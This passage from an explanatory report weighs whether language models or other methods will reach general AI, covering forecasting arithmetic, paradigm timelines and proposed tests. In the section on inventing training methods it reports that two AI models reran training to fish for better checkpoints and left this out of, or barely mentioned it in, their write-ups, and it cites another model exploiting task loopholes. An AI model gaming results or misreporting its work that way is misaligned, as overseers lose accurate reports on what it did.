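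That count includes only experience inside the game, not the trillions of tokens the model was trained on beforehand. People also bring years of experience to the test. ARC Prize's staff had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, but they now say that frontier models, once they understand a game, generally play about as efficiently as people.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work. Its next version, due in early 2027, will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

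### Chollet's programme at Ndea

Chollet and Knoop also founded Ndea, a laboratory that aims to reach AGI through program synthesis. According to Turing Post, the original plan was for deep learning to recognise patterns and narrow the search, and for program synthesis to do the abstract reasoning. That would put Ndea's system in the disputed group with AlphaProof.

A more radical idea from the laboratory is "symbolic descent", which Envisioning's *symbolic descent* describes as a search for the shortest program that captures the structure of the data. Deep learning would instead fit a large number of weights. Gradient descent can't search for programs directly. A weight can change from 3 to 3.8, but there is nothing halfway between "mirror" and "shift", so the search has to jump from one program to another. If AGI required symbolic descent, both the broad and narrow claims would be false.

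But one of Ndea's researchers helped build a version that does use gradients. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that people have to design the list of operations for a symbolic search by hand. In this system, one network invents a small programming language during training, and a second network runs the programs one symbol at a time.

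To make this trainable, the system temporarily replaces the choice of a single symbol with a blend, such as 70% of one symbol and 30% of another. A slight change in the blend slightly changes the output, so gradient descent can train the language. For a new task, the system generates an initial program and uses gradient descent again to improve it until it fits the examples.

The system has discrete symbols and programs that it can recombine, which Marcus and Chollet say ordinary networks lack. It learned all of them by gradient descent. If a later system based on this design reached AGI, Chollet would have been right about program synthesis, and the broad claim would still be true.

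## What each claim implies for timelines

Even if language models can't reach AGI, another kind of neural network, or a method outside deep learning, might get there soon. Doubts about language models therefore don't justify the common conclusion that AGI must be far away. A forecast has to combine how likely each position is with how soon AGI would arrive if that position were true.

### Splitting a forecast

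The chance of AGI by a given date is a sum over three cases: the narrow claim is true, only the broad claim is true, or neither is true.

P(AGI by the date) = P(narrow) × P(arrival if narrow) + P(broad only) × P(arrival if broad only) + P(neither) × P(arrival if neither)

Each arrival chance includes general AI reached by any method, because another method could succeed first even if language models would eventually have succeeded. In this invented example, which looks six years ahead, two people agree on the arrival chances but disagree about whether language models could reach general AI.

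| Position | Chance of AGI within six years if true | Supporter's weight | Sceptic's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow claim true | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Only the broad claim true | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Neither true | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Overall chance of AGI within six years | | 0.565 | 0.445 |

The supporter's total is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.565, and the sceptic's is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.445. The sceptic is much less confident in language models, but their forecast is only 12 percentage points lower because they still expect some other kind of deep learning to work. If they had moved the same 0.3 of probability to "neither", their forecast would have fallen to 0.34. Someone who agrees with LeCun should therefore expect AGI sooner than someone who agrees with Marcus, other things being equal.

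The disagreement matters most for short-term forecasts. For two years ahead, the arrival chances might be 0.4, 0.05 and 0.01, which gives the supporter a forecast of 22% and the sceptic 12%. For thirty years ahead, the chances might be 0.95, 0.85 and 0.5, which gives forecasts of 87% and 84%.

### Alexander's argument about paradigms

Timelines depend heavily on how likely AGI is to arrive by a given date if only the broad claim is true. Scott Alexander suggested a way to estimate this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026). He accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a breakthrough as big as the transformer, and considers how long we should expect to wait for one.

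He uses Lindy's law, the same rule that gave scaling a 78% chance of lasting another two years. To derive its formula, imagine looking in on a period of unknown length at a random moment. The fraction of the period that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If T years have passed, the period will last at least t more years only if that fraction is at most T/(T + t). So

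P(lasts t more years) = T / (T + t)

and the chance that a new paradigm arrives within t years is t/(T + t). This chance reaches one half when t equals T, and one quarter when t is T/3. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so there is a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, was 16 years old, so the corresponding figures are about five years and 16 years.

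With T = 9, the chance of a new paradigm within six years is 6/15, or 0.4, the same as in the invented example. Alexander points out that a new paradigm has a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years, which is about when people who think language models can reach AGI expect it to happen. He concludes that needing a new paradigm is no reason to put AGI off to some vague future.

#### The next paradigm may not be the last

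His calculation assumes that one advance would be enough. If there is only a 50% chance that the next one supplies everything missing, the 25% chance within three years drops to about 13%, plus a little in case another follows quickly. The brain-like system Byrnes has in mind might need only one new learning algorithm. But a system that needed LeCun's world models, a way to prevent forgetting and a way to plan over months could need several advances, and Lindy's law can't show how many.

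#### The choice of T

The same rule also gives very different answers when time is measured from a different advance in Alexander's history of AI.

| Advance that starts the clock | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of a comparable advance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long chains of thought, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |
| Tuning on human feedback, 2022 | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years |
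| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years 4 months | 16 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years |

Alexander chose 2017 and 2010 because sceptics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong with language models or transformers, so AGI would need to depart from existing methods around that point. He also thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning. This is a fair reply to LeCun but is less effective against Byrnes, who thinks the most likely route lies outside deep learning and might therefore count from 1967.

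The same rule would have worked poorly in 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron. It would have given a 50% chance of the next big advance by 1985, but by Alexander's dates deep learning arrived in 2010. Under the rule, a wait that long had a 21% chance, so this history doesn't refute it but does show how wide the range of possible outcomes is.

Later advances may also be harder to find than earlier ones. Alexander answers that fields usually attract more researchers as they grow, which tends to keep the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has grown unusually fast. Suppose the amount of research has doubled every two years since 2017. At that rate, the field would do as much work in the next two years as in the previous nine. If new ideas stayed equally hard to find, the 50% point would then come after two years instead of nine. Alexander therefore treats the Lindy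 figures as an upper bound on the wait, but this holds only if the extra researchers outweigh the growing difficulty.

Those researchers also have to be looking for a new paradigm. According to Alexander, companies won't risk much on new paradigms while language models keep improving. Some commenters on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, agreed and expected companies to search in earnest only if scaling stalled. If these commenters are right, the success of language models delays the alternative, and the serious search for it has hardly begun.

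#### Time to scale up

A new method doesn't become powerful on the day someone invents it. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Adding a delay of d years changes the chance that the new method is ready within t years to

(t − d) / (T + t − d)

With T = 9, the chance within six years is 40% with no delay, 31% with a two-year delay and 10% with a five-year delay. In the invented example, a five-year delay would reduce the sceptic's forecast from 44.5% to 23.5%.

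Alexander replies that most of those five years went into scaling up, and the industry has already done that. If someone found a new method in 2030, any leading company could quickly give it enough computation to train a network the size of a human brain. This argument is convincing for a method that runs on the same chips and learns from the same data as current methods. It is less so for robots that need recordings of their own actions, or for Sutton and Javed's 20-watt learner, which needs hardware that doesn't exist yet.

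A reader on Alexander's blog raised another reason for delay. The first AI that truly learns on the job might learn 100 times more slowly than a person. It would need 500 or 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a person learns from five or ten, so nobody would want to employ it. Such a system would improve gradually in the laboratory but become useful only when it needed about as few examples as people do.

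Alexander's last argument is that a new paradigm would continue from where language models stopped. He imagines a few months of confusion while companies try proposals they already have, then progress at the old rate. Several candidates already exist on a small scale, including LeCun's JEPA and continual backprop. But "a few months" is a guess, and the Lindy calculation gives a median wait of nine years for the same event.

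### If language models invent their successor

Language models might never be able to do most cognitive work themselves but still be good enough at AI research to find a method that can. In that case, the narrow claim would be false, but AGI could arrive almost as soon as if it were true.

Consider the sceptic again. Suppose that, if only the broad claim is true, AGI has a 30% chance of arriving within six years when people do the research mostly by themselves, and a 70% chance when language models can do most of it. If q is the chance that they can, then

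P(arrival if broad only) = q × 0.7 + (1 − q) × 0.3

If q is 0.25, the result is 0.4, as before. If q is 0.6, the result is 0.54, and the sceptic's overall forecast rises from 44.5% to 54.3%, close to the supporter's 56.5%. So whether language models can do AI research may matter as much for timelines as whether they can reach AGI.

In June 2026, Byrnes wrote that language models are, and always will be, worse than people at the kind of research that invents a new AI paradigm. He expects them to help the way the programming library PyTorch and the code-sharing site GitHub do, without adding much to the quantity or quality of thought put into the problem. He therefore forecasts as if research will continue much as usual.

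In the RAND Corporation report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe a general version of this view, in which present architectures can neither reach AGI nor invent the architectures that could. They distinguish this stronger claim from ordinary doubts about scaling. On this view, breakthroughs in areas such as world models or neurosymbolic AI require creative conceptual leaps that present systems can't reliably make, so people have to make them.

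The mathematical results of 2026 came after the RAND report and count against the stronger claim. But a new proof is easy to check, whereas the value of a new training method may become clear only after an expensive experiment. In Epoch AI's October 2026 test, two leading models failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one.

Even models that can't make conceptual leaps could help a great deal if the right idea already exists and nobody has tested it properly. They could write the code, run thousands of small experiments and discard the failures. How much time this saves depends on how much of the research they can do. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

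1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does half the work ten times faster, research overall goes only 1.8 times faster, and even infinitely fast AI would at most double its speed. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes careers advice and a podcast about AI, similarly argued in early 2026 that AI companies do many things besides writing software, so some other part of research would soon become the bottleneck if software engineering were free and instant. And because improvements get harder to find, a company might need a lot of help from AI just to maintain its old pace.

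METR's October assessment of Anthropic weakens that last objection, because METR attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to AI. But that acceleration was in improving language models, so the assessment doesn't settle the dispute with Byrnes, who was talking about replacing them.

### Forecasts by position

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, based its newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), mainly on METR's assessment. The forecast covers two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, a higher standard than AGI as defined here. All of the forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher would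 probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development substantially. They gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The forecasters made four simple extrapolations from measures such as how much AI speeds up staff and how many research tasks it automates, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their own model gave a median of February 2027 for the AI researcher, once they kept only the simulated futures in which AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast, a figure they inferred from METR's report. Much of the evidence comes from one company, which makes the agreement between these methods less impressive. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%, so either events moved unusually fast or something was wrong with the model. The forecasters said they couldn't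 yet tell what they had got wrong.

The same group had changed its forecasts before. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that a new model had impressed him, and he cut the time horizon he thought such an AI would need at 80% reliability from three years to one. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method that measures how much faster programmers work with AI and extrapolates the part above normal speed. If they work 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, they will work nine times as fast in two years. The forecasts changed only slightly in that update and much more three months later.

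This forecast depends only partly on the narrow claim. It requires language models, or something close to them, to take over AI research, but those models could then build a different kind of system. So a person could accept the forecast and still think LeCun is right that language models will never be enough.

Other forecasters made smaller changes. Mowshowitz (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and said it would be surprising but not shocking if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also reports that Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton, now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano, who coined "prosaic AGI", expects very rapid progress soon and thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months.

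Demis Hassabis is between the supporters and the sceptics, giving even odds that one or two big ideas are missing. In January 2026 he told Big Technology that these might concern continual learning, memory and long-term planning. In May, according to *Demis Hassabis AGI 框架与判断* (2026), a Chinese summary of his interviews, he said that pretraining, human feedback and chains of thought would almost certainly be part of the final design. His forecast shortened from "within five years" in April to three to five years in June and two to three years in October, according to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). He means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, which is higher than this report's standard for AGI. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, adds that he has proposed an "Einstein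 Test" for recognising it.

*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that it makes little sense to list unsolved research problems and then expect all of them to be solved so soon. It suggests forecasting each missing ability separately, for example continual learning, world models, reasoning, hierarchical planning and creative idea generation. If each of these five had an independent 60% chance of being achieved within three years, the chance of achieving all five would be about 8%.

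But the five aren't independent, since one advance might solve several, and Hassabis thinks it quite possible that no breakthrough is missing. Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of arriving within three years if existing methods are enough, and a chance x if they aren't. If the two cases are equally likely, the overall chance is 0.4 + 0.5x. A 50% chance of AGI within three years then requires x to be only 0.2. For him to be 70% confident, x would have to be 0.6, and the objection would have much more force.

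Byrnes guessed in June that general AI would probably take 5 to 25 years, but said it might take more or less. LeCun's published estimates are older. Sarma and colleagues quote his October 2024 statement that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. That December, according to DoNews' *杨立昆*, he said AGI was at least five or six years away.

| Forecaster | Position | Milestone | Forecast | Made in |
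|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Language models can lead to the automation of AI research | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | The same | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Hassabis | Even odds that big ideas are missing | All the cognitive abilities of the human mind | 2028–2029 | October 2026 |
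| LeCun | Only the broad claim | Human-level AI | About 2030–2034, with a long tail | Late 2024 |
| Byrnes | Leans towards neither claim | Powerful AI of a new kind | About 2031–2051, with low confidence | June 2026 |

The forecasts fall in the order one would expect from the positions, but the gaps between them are smaller than the arguments about language models might suggest. LeCun's range begins only a year or so after Hassabis's ends, although LeCun rejects language models and Hassabis expects their methods to be part of AGI. Both sceptics in the table expect a new method fairly soon.

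The RAND report gives later dates for such views. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models do most of the drafting, assign the late 2020s to early 2030s to people who think scaling is enough, the mid-2030s to 2040s to those who think deep learning needs targeted innovations, and the 2050s or later to those who think it has fundamental limits. LeCun, one of their main examples of someone who wants a new paradigm, gives an earlier estimate than the range for either of the last two groups. These ranges describe what each view could imply, so they can't replace people's own forecasts.

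A timeline can depend more on how general AI is defined than on which of the two claims one accepts. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Both questions cover much the same work, but the second also covers deployment across the economy.

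News about language models can also move short forecasts a long way in either direction. According to 80,000 Hours, forecasts shortened after the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, then lengthened in 2025, when training on mathematics and code didn't make models much better at messier tasks such as organising an event. That year, the date for strong AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from July 2031 to November 2033. In early 2026 many experts shortened their forecasts again.

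### Why computing growth may slow around 2030

80,000 Hours describes 2028 to 2032 as a possible make-or-break period for AGI. The AI industry has grown quickly partly by taking chips, electricity and skilled staff from other uses. If present growth continues, AI will use a huge share of each by 2032, and after that it can grow only as fast as their supply.

A hypothetical example shows how abruptly growth in the supply of chips for AI can slow. Suppose AI uses 10% of this year's advanced chips, its demand triples every year, and total production grows by half each year. AI's share then doubles each year, to 20%, 40% and 80%. It can't double again, so growth in the supply of chips for AI has to fall from 200% a year towards 50%.

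Money could run short at about the same time, since the next training run might cost $1 trillion or even $10 trillion. Investors would pay that only if they were already convinced that AI would replace human labour on a massive scale. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also expected growth in training computation and in the research workforce to slow, not counting any help from AI. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will use up high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032, so data and chips for language models could run short at the same time.

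Progress would slow considerably but not stop. When computation grows fourfold a year, as it has for a decade, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. If it grew by only 50% a year, the same increase would take almost six years. Better algorithms would make up for some of this. If they kept cutting the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, a tenfold increase in effective computation would take about 18 months after the slowdown, compared with 11 months before it. But researchers need computation to test new algorithms, so algorithmic progress might slow too.

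The narrow claim is the most exposed, because it depends on continued scaling. If it is true, much of the chance of AGI falls in the years before the slowdown, and if those years pass without AGI, the claim itself becomes less likely. In the invented example, the supporter gave it 50% and an 80% chance of delivering AGI within six years. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2032, the probability of the narrow claim falls to

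0.5 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.565) = 0.23

The probability that only the broad claim is true rises from 40% to 55%, and the probability that neither is true rises from 10% to 22%. The supporter would by then mostly agree with LeCun, just because the time had passed.

The broad claim depends less on growth, because a more efficient method could use the large stock of chips that companies had already bought. If Byrnes is right that human-level AI could run on something like a single gaming graphics card, the supply of chips would hardly matter for his kind of AGI. A stall would give companies more reason to look for new methods, as Alexander expects, but they would have less money for the search if disappointed investors withdrew. Alexander's few months of confusion could then last years.

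If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, AI would take over AI research before chips ran short, so none of this would matter much.

### How suddenly AGI might arrive, and what safety research would still apply

If language models reach AGI by steady scaling, the models just before it will be almost as capable and already in wide use, which gives governments and researchers some warning. A new method could bring a much more sudden change, because it could go from a small demonstration to the largest data centres within months. The change would be slower if the method's early versions were poor and took years to improve. Some safety work would be useful in either case, such as restricting what an AI system can access, testing it before release and protecting its weights from theft. Other safety work depends on how the system is designed. Researchers can check a language model's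 written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but a JEPA plans in lists of numbers, and Silver and Sutton expect future agents to reason in whatever form works best. Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AGI safe, finds that most research on aligning language models doesn't apply to the systems he expects.

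## Observations that would tell the two claims apart

A supporter and a sceptic of language models could wait for AGI to settle their disagreement, but an observation that one of them expects much more than the other would settle it sooner. The likelihood ratio measures how useful an observation is for this purpose:

LR = P(observation if the narrow claim is true) / P(observation if only the broad claim is true)

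Updating on an observation means multiplying the odds between the two positions by this ratio. A ratio close to 1 hardly changes the odds, however impressive the observation is.

### Why another record changes little

Suppose language models have a 95% chance of setting a new record in mathematics or coding next year if the narrow claim is true, and an 85% chance if only the broad claim is true. The second figure is high because LeCun already grants that language models are good at both. The likelihood ratio for a new record is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, so a person who gave the narrow claim a 50% probability would raise it to 53%. A year without a record would be more informative. Its likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.15, or one third, so the same person would lower the probability from 50% to 25%.

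Ten such records would multiply the odds by about 3 if each were independent evidence, but one improved model often sets several records at once.

The ratio also depends on why someone doubts language models. Suppose a supporter would have given the mathematical proofs of 2026 a 70% chance in advance. A sceptic who thought models could only reuse their training text might have given them 5%, for a ratio of 14. A sceptic who thought the main problem was that models struggle to learn on the job might have given them 60%, for a ratio of 1.2. The proofs should therefore lead the first sceptic to reconsider but barely change the second's view.

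Six kinds of test could have ratios further from 1.

| Test | Expected if the narrow claim is true | Expected if only the broad claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts withheld from training | Large enough models learn the concepts and extend them | Models handle one new concept but fail when many depend on one another |
| Inventing training methods | Models come to match new human methods | Models mostly adjust methods that people have already found |
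| Learning a job over months | Performance keeps rising with notes and ordinary retraining | Performance levels off early |
| Learning a physical skill in hours | Possible, but AGI doesn't require it | Systems trained on video and action learn much faster |
| Equal computation | Language models stay competitive across most cognitive work | Another kind of network overtakes them |
| Growing computation | Gains continue until AGI | Gains stop on some necessary kinds of work |

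### Concepts withheld from training

Byrnes proposes removing linear algebra from the training text, which would be hard because so much modern science and engineering uses it. Training only on old text is easier, since nobody in 1930 could write about ideas that came later.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They showed such models a few short Python programs and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. All the correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, a model given a function that moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet wrote the reverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Larger models did steadily better, but still far worse than models trained on web text, which includes code.

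Both sides would expect this from such a weak model. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, Talkie scored 22.6%, a modern model with 7 billion weights scored 25.5%, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2%. Talkie's failures may therefore come from its size rather than the concepts it lacks. Old text is also poor training material because machines have to transcribe it from paper. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same computation. Simple cleaning of the text raised that to 70%.

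Leakage causes the opposite problem, because a model can succeed by drawing on text written after its cut-off. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, because modern text with wrong dates got through the filter. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by asking a model about 2,344 historical events and counting correct answers about events after the model's cut-off. But a model that can't answer questions about earlier events either will pass this check even if its training data contain leaks.

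A modest risk of leakage can make a good test much less informative. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of passing if the narrow claim is true and a 15% chance if only the broad claim is true, so a pass is 4 times as likely in the first case. If there is also a 30% chance that leaked text gives the answer away, the chances of passing rise to 72% and about 41%, and a pass is only about 1.8 times as likely in the first case.

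Demis Hassabis has proposed a much harder version, in which a model trained on knowledge up to 1911 tries to discover general relativity. Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese summary of a report in Nature, describes an attempt by the independent researcher Michael Hla. He trained a model on text from before 1900, then described experiments to it, such as those on the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the thought experiment about a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics without connecting the phenomena. According to his model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, one version has 3.29 billion weights, and the standard version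 includes some data from after 1900.

Success here would be much more informative than failure. Few people could have discovered general relativity, so a model could fail and still do most cognitive work. If the chance of success is 30% under the narrow claim and 5% otherwise, a success has a likelihood ratio of 6 and would raise someone's confidence in the narrow claim from 50% to 86%. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.74 and would lower that confidence from 50% to only 42%.

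Researchers have also tested smaller discoveries. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained language models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects. They counted a discovery when a proposal exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cut-off. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. The explanation is statistical. Many one-off facts in a sample suggest that many more true facts lie outside it, so a well-calibrated model gives more probability to statements it has never seen. Some of those are true and some are false. If a fraction g of the model's plausible new proposals is true, then

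discoveries / errors = g / (1 − g)

With g at 0.2, the model makes four errors for every discovery. The experiments show that language models can find facts that nobody gave them, but a new formula still combines known elements in a known notation, which most sceptics would expect language models to be able to do.

*InquiTree* (2026) tested research agents on problems taken from scientific papers and found that they did worse on papers published after their training ended. It concludes that the agents can't yet extrapolate reliably to new problems. But some of the training cut-off dates are estimates, and part of the drop may be due to models having already read the answers in the older papers.

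### Inventing a training method

AI research is cognitive work, so a general AI should be able to do it. Epoch AI has begun testing whether models can find a new training method by themselves. The test compares their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method developed by people and described in a paper that the first two models tested had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In SDPO, a language model attempts a task and gets feedback. The same model then acts as the teacher, with the feedback in its context, and training moves the predictions it makes without the feedback towards the teacher's.

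GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. They had to propose a method, write the code, run experiments and keep improving the result. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over a strong baseline. Epoch AI lowered that figure to 15% after accounting for the method's slower training and excluding gains outside the task's scope. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

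Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their final write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them at all.

The likelihood ratio of this failure is close to 1, because the narrow claim doesn't imply that the models of mid-2026 had reached AGI. A shortage of ideas also doesn't fully explain the result. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later and had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, didn't match it, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper's text. If a model can't get a known method to work, its failure is weak evidence about whether it could have thought of one.

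Models do better when they have a definite score to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that reduce faults such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers and also worked on a model more than four times as large. Starting from the researchers' ideas didn't help the agents. But the researchers had at most eight hours each, while the agents could test one short training run after another against public benchmarks. Similarly, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 was the best both at training a small image classifier quickly and at exploiting loopholes in the task.

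Agents have done worse when experts judge the whole project. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes tests by CRUX, a Princeton project that gives agents the research question from an unpublished study and has the study's human authors grade the results. The authors rejected the agents' papers.

These results fit a distinction that Anthropic drew in June, when, according to The Decoder, it said that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. Both claims are compatible with that. A better test would require models to produce a method as different from its predecessors as the transformer was, although people produce one only every decade or so. An easier option is to repeat Epoch AI's test with each generation of models and watch the trend. The researchers would need a new human paper every time, because later models will have been trained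 on the old one. Some papers will be harder to match than others.

### Learning a job or a physical skill

Suppose an agent works at a company for six months, keeping notes while its weights stay fixed. Each month, the agent and a new human employee get fresh tasks of similar difficulty. If Byrnes is right, the notes will help at first, but then the agent will stop improving while the employee continues to improve. Steady improvement by the agent over all six months would be strong evidence against his argument. A second agent could have the usual training applied to its weights every night, which the narrow claim allows.

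Current measurements cover much shorter periods. METR's longest horizon is 27 hours of human work, while six months in a job come to about 1,000 hours. The experiment must also use the same model throughout. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and a company that switched models halfway couldn't tell whether the agent had learned or the new model was better. The staff might also learn to write clearer instructions, which would make the agent seem to improve.

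LeCun's comparison with a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours could be turned into a direct test of physical skills. Researchers could give a language model and a system trained on video the same robot, the same unfamiliar task and 20 hours of practice. The humanoid tests by Artificial Analysis come close to the language model's half of this experiment, but they didn't include a video-trained system for comparison. If the language model did better, LeCun's case would be much weaker. If it did worse, the narrow claim could still be true, because most cognitive work doesn't require physical skill.

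In both cases, someone also has to find out where the ability came from. Companies say little about their training data, and a leading model may have learned from millions of images and simulated robots as well as text.

### Overtaking at equal computation

Systems that aren't language models already beat them at particular tasks. AlphaZero is better at chess, for example, but that is about equally likely under either claim, so its likelihood ratio is about 1. It would be more informative if another kind of neural network overtook language models across a wide range of cognitive work with the same training budget.

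The two systems would also need the same information, which they didn't have in the game that Alaswad and colleagues used.

A single comparison at a small budget can mislead too. Suppose the error rate of language models falls as 0.4 × C^−0.10 and a rival's as 0.8 × C^−0.15, where C is computation relative to a small first experiment. At C = 1 the rival makes twice as many errors. The curves cross when

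C^0.05 = 2

which gives C = 2^20, or about a million times the first budget. A company that looked only at the first experiment would abandon the better method. Researchers therefore have to measure how quickly each system improves at several budgets, and even then the curves may bend before they meet.

If a rival method reached AGI first, that would count strongly against the claim that language models would be first, but less against the claim that they can reach AGI at all, since they might still do so later at greater cost.

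### A halt while computation grows

If developers kept increasing computation and language models stopped improving at work they still did badly, that would be strong evidence against the narrow claim. So far this hasn't happened on METR's time horizons or the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects.

A halt would be hard to recognise quickly. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of more than 12, while a year's growth at the present rate is about tenfold. One disappointing result could easily be a measurement error. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR chose to treat the data. To establish a halt, several models in a row would have to fall short on tests that still had room for higher scores.

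Progress could also halt in only some areas, as Byrnes expects, so testers would need to report results separately for each kind of work, especially long, poorly defined tasks. If computation stopped growing at the same time, as it may around 2030, a halt would show only that developers had run out of chips or money.

### Do the 2026 proofs contain new concepts?

In March 2026 Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had produced no useful new conceptual frameworks. But the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May a real conceptual advance, according to Zhang. He said the model had introduced some new abstractions on a small scale rather than simply searching by brute force. He added that, unlike Einstein, it was still combining ideas from the existing literature.

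*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) gives a reason to expect this limit. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes deduction, which draws conclusions from known premises, from abduction, which invents a hypothesis to explain an observation. He thinks a language model could plausibly have derived the consequences of general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but is "structurally incapable" of proposing those assumptions. Einstein had too little data to find them by looking for patterns, and they can't be deduced because they are the starting point. As a remedy, Zahavy proposes a world model that learns from several kinds of data and follows consistent physics.

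On this view, even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weak evidence, because a proof is deduction from accepted axioms. But at every step of a long proof, the rules allow far too many moves to try them all, so a mathematician has to guess which intermediate results and definitions will be useful. The small abstractions that Mullainathan noticed are guesses of this kind. Zahavy's distinction between deduction and invention is therefore less clear in practice than in logic, and the proofs are evidence against the strongest form of his claim.

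These results don't show that a model can found a new field. One practical sign of that would be other mathematicians using a model's definition on problems it was not made for. That usually takes years, and the first of these results is only seven months old.

Physics provides some evidence for the sceptics. Zhang reports that Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model of orbital mechanics many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's laws. The model produced a different wrong law for each system instead of one law of gravity. But it failed at learning a general law from examples of motion, which a network trained on video would also have to do, so the failure is as much a problem for the broad claim as for the narrow one.

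### How past predictions have done

In a January 2022 podcast, LeCun said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He believed that no text explained this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, however powerful it became. Within about a year, text-only models were answering such questions correctly. His example was on the internet by then, but the models could also handle variations of it. The failed prediction is unusually useful because LeCun stated it so clearly.

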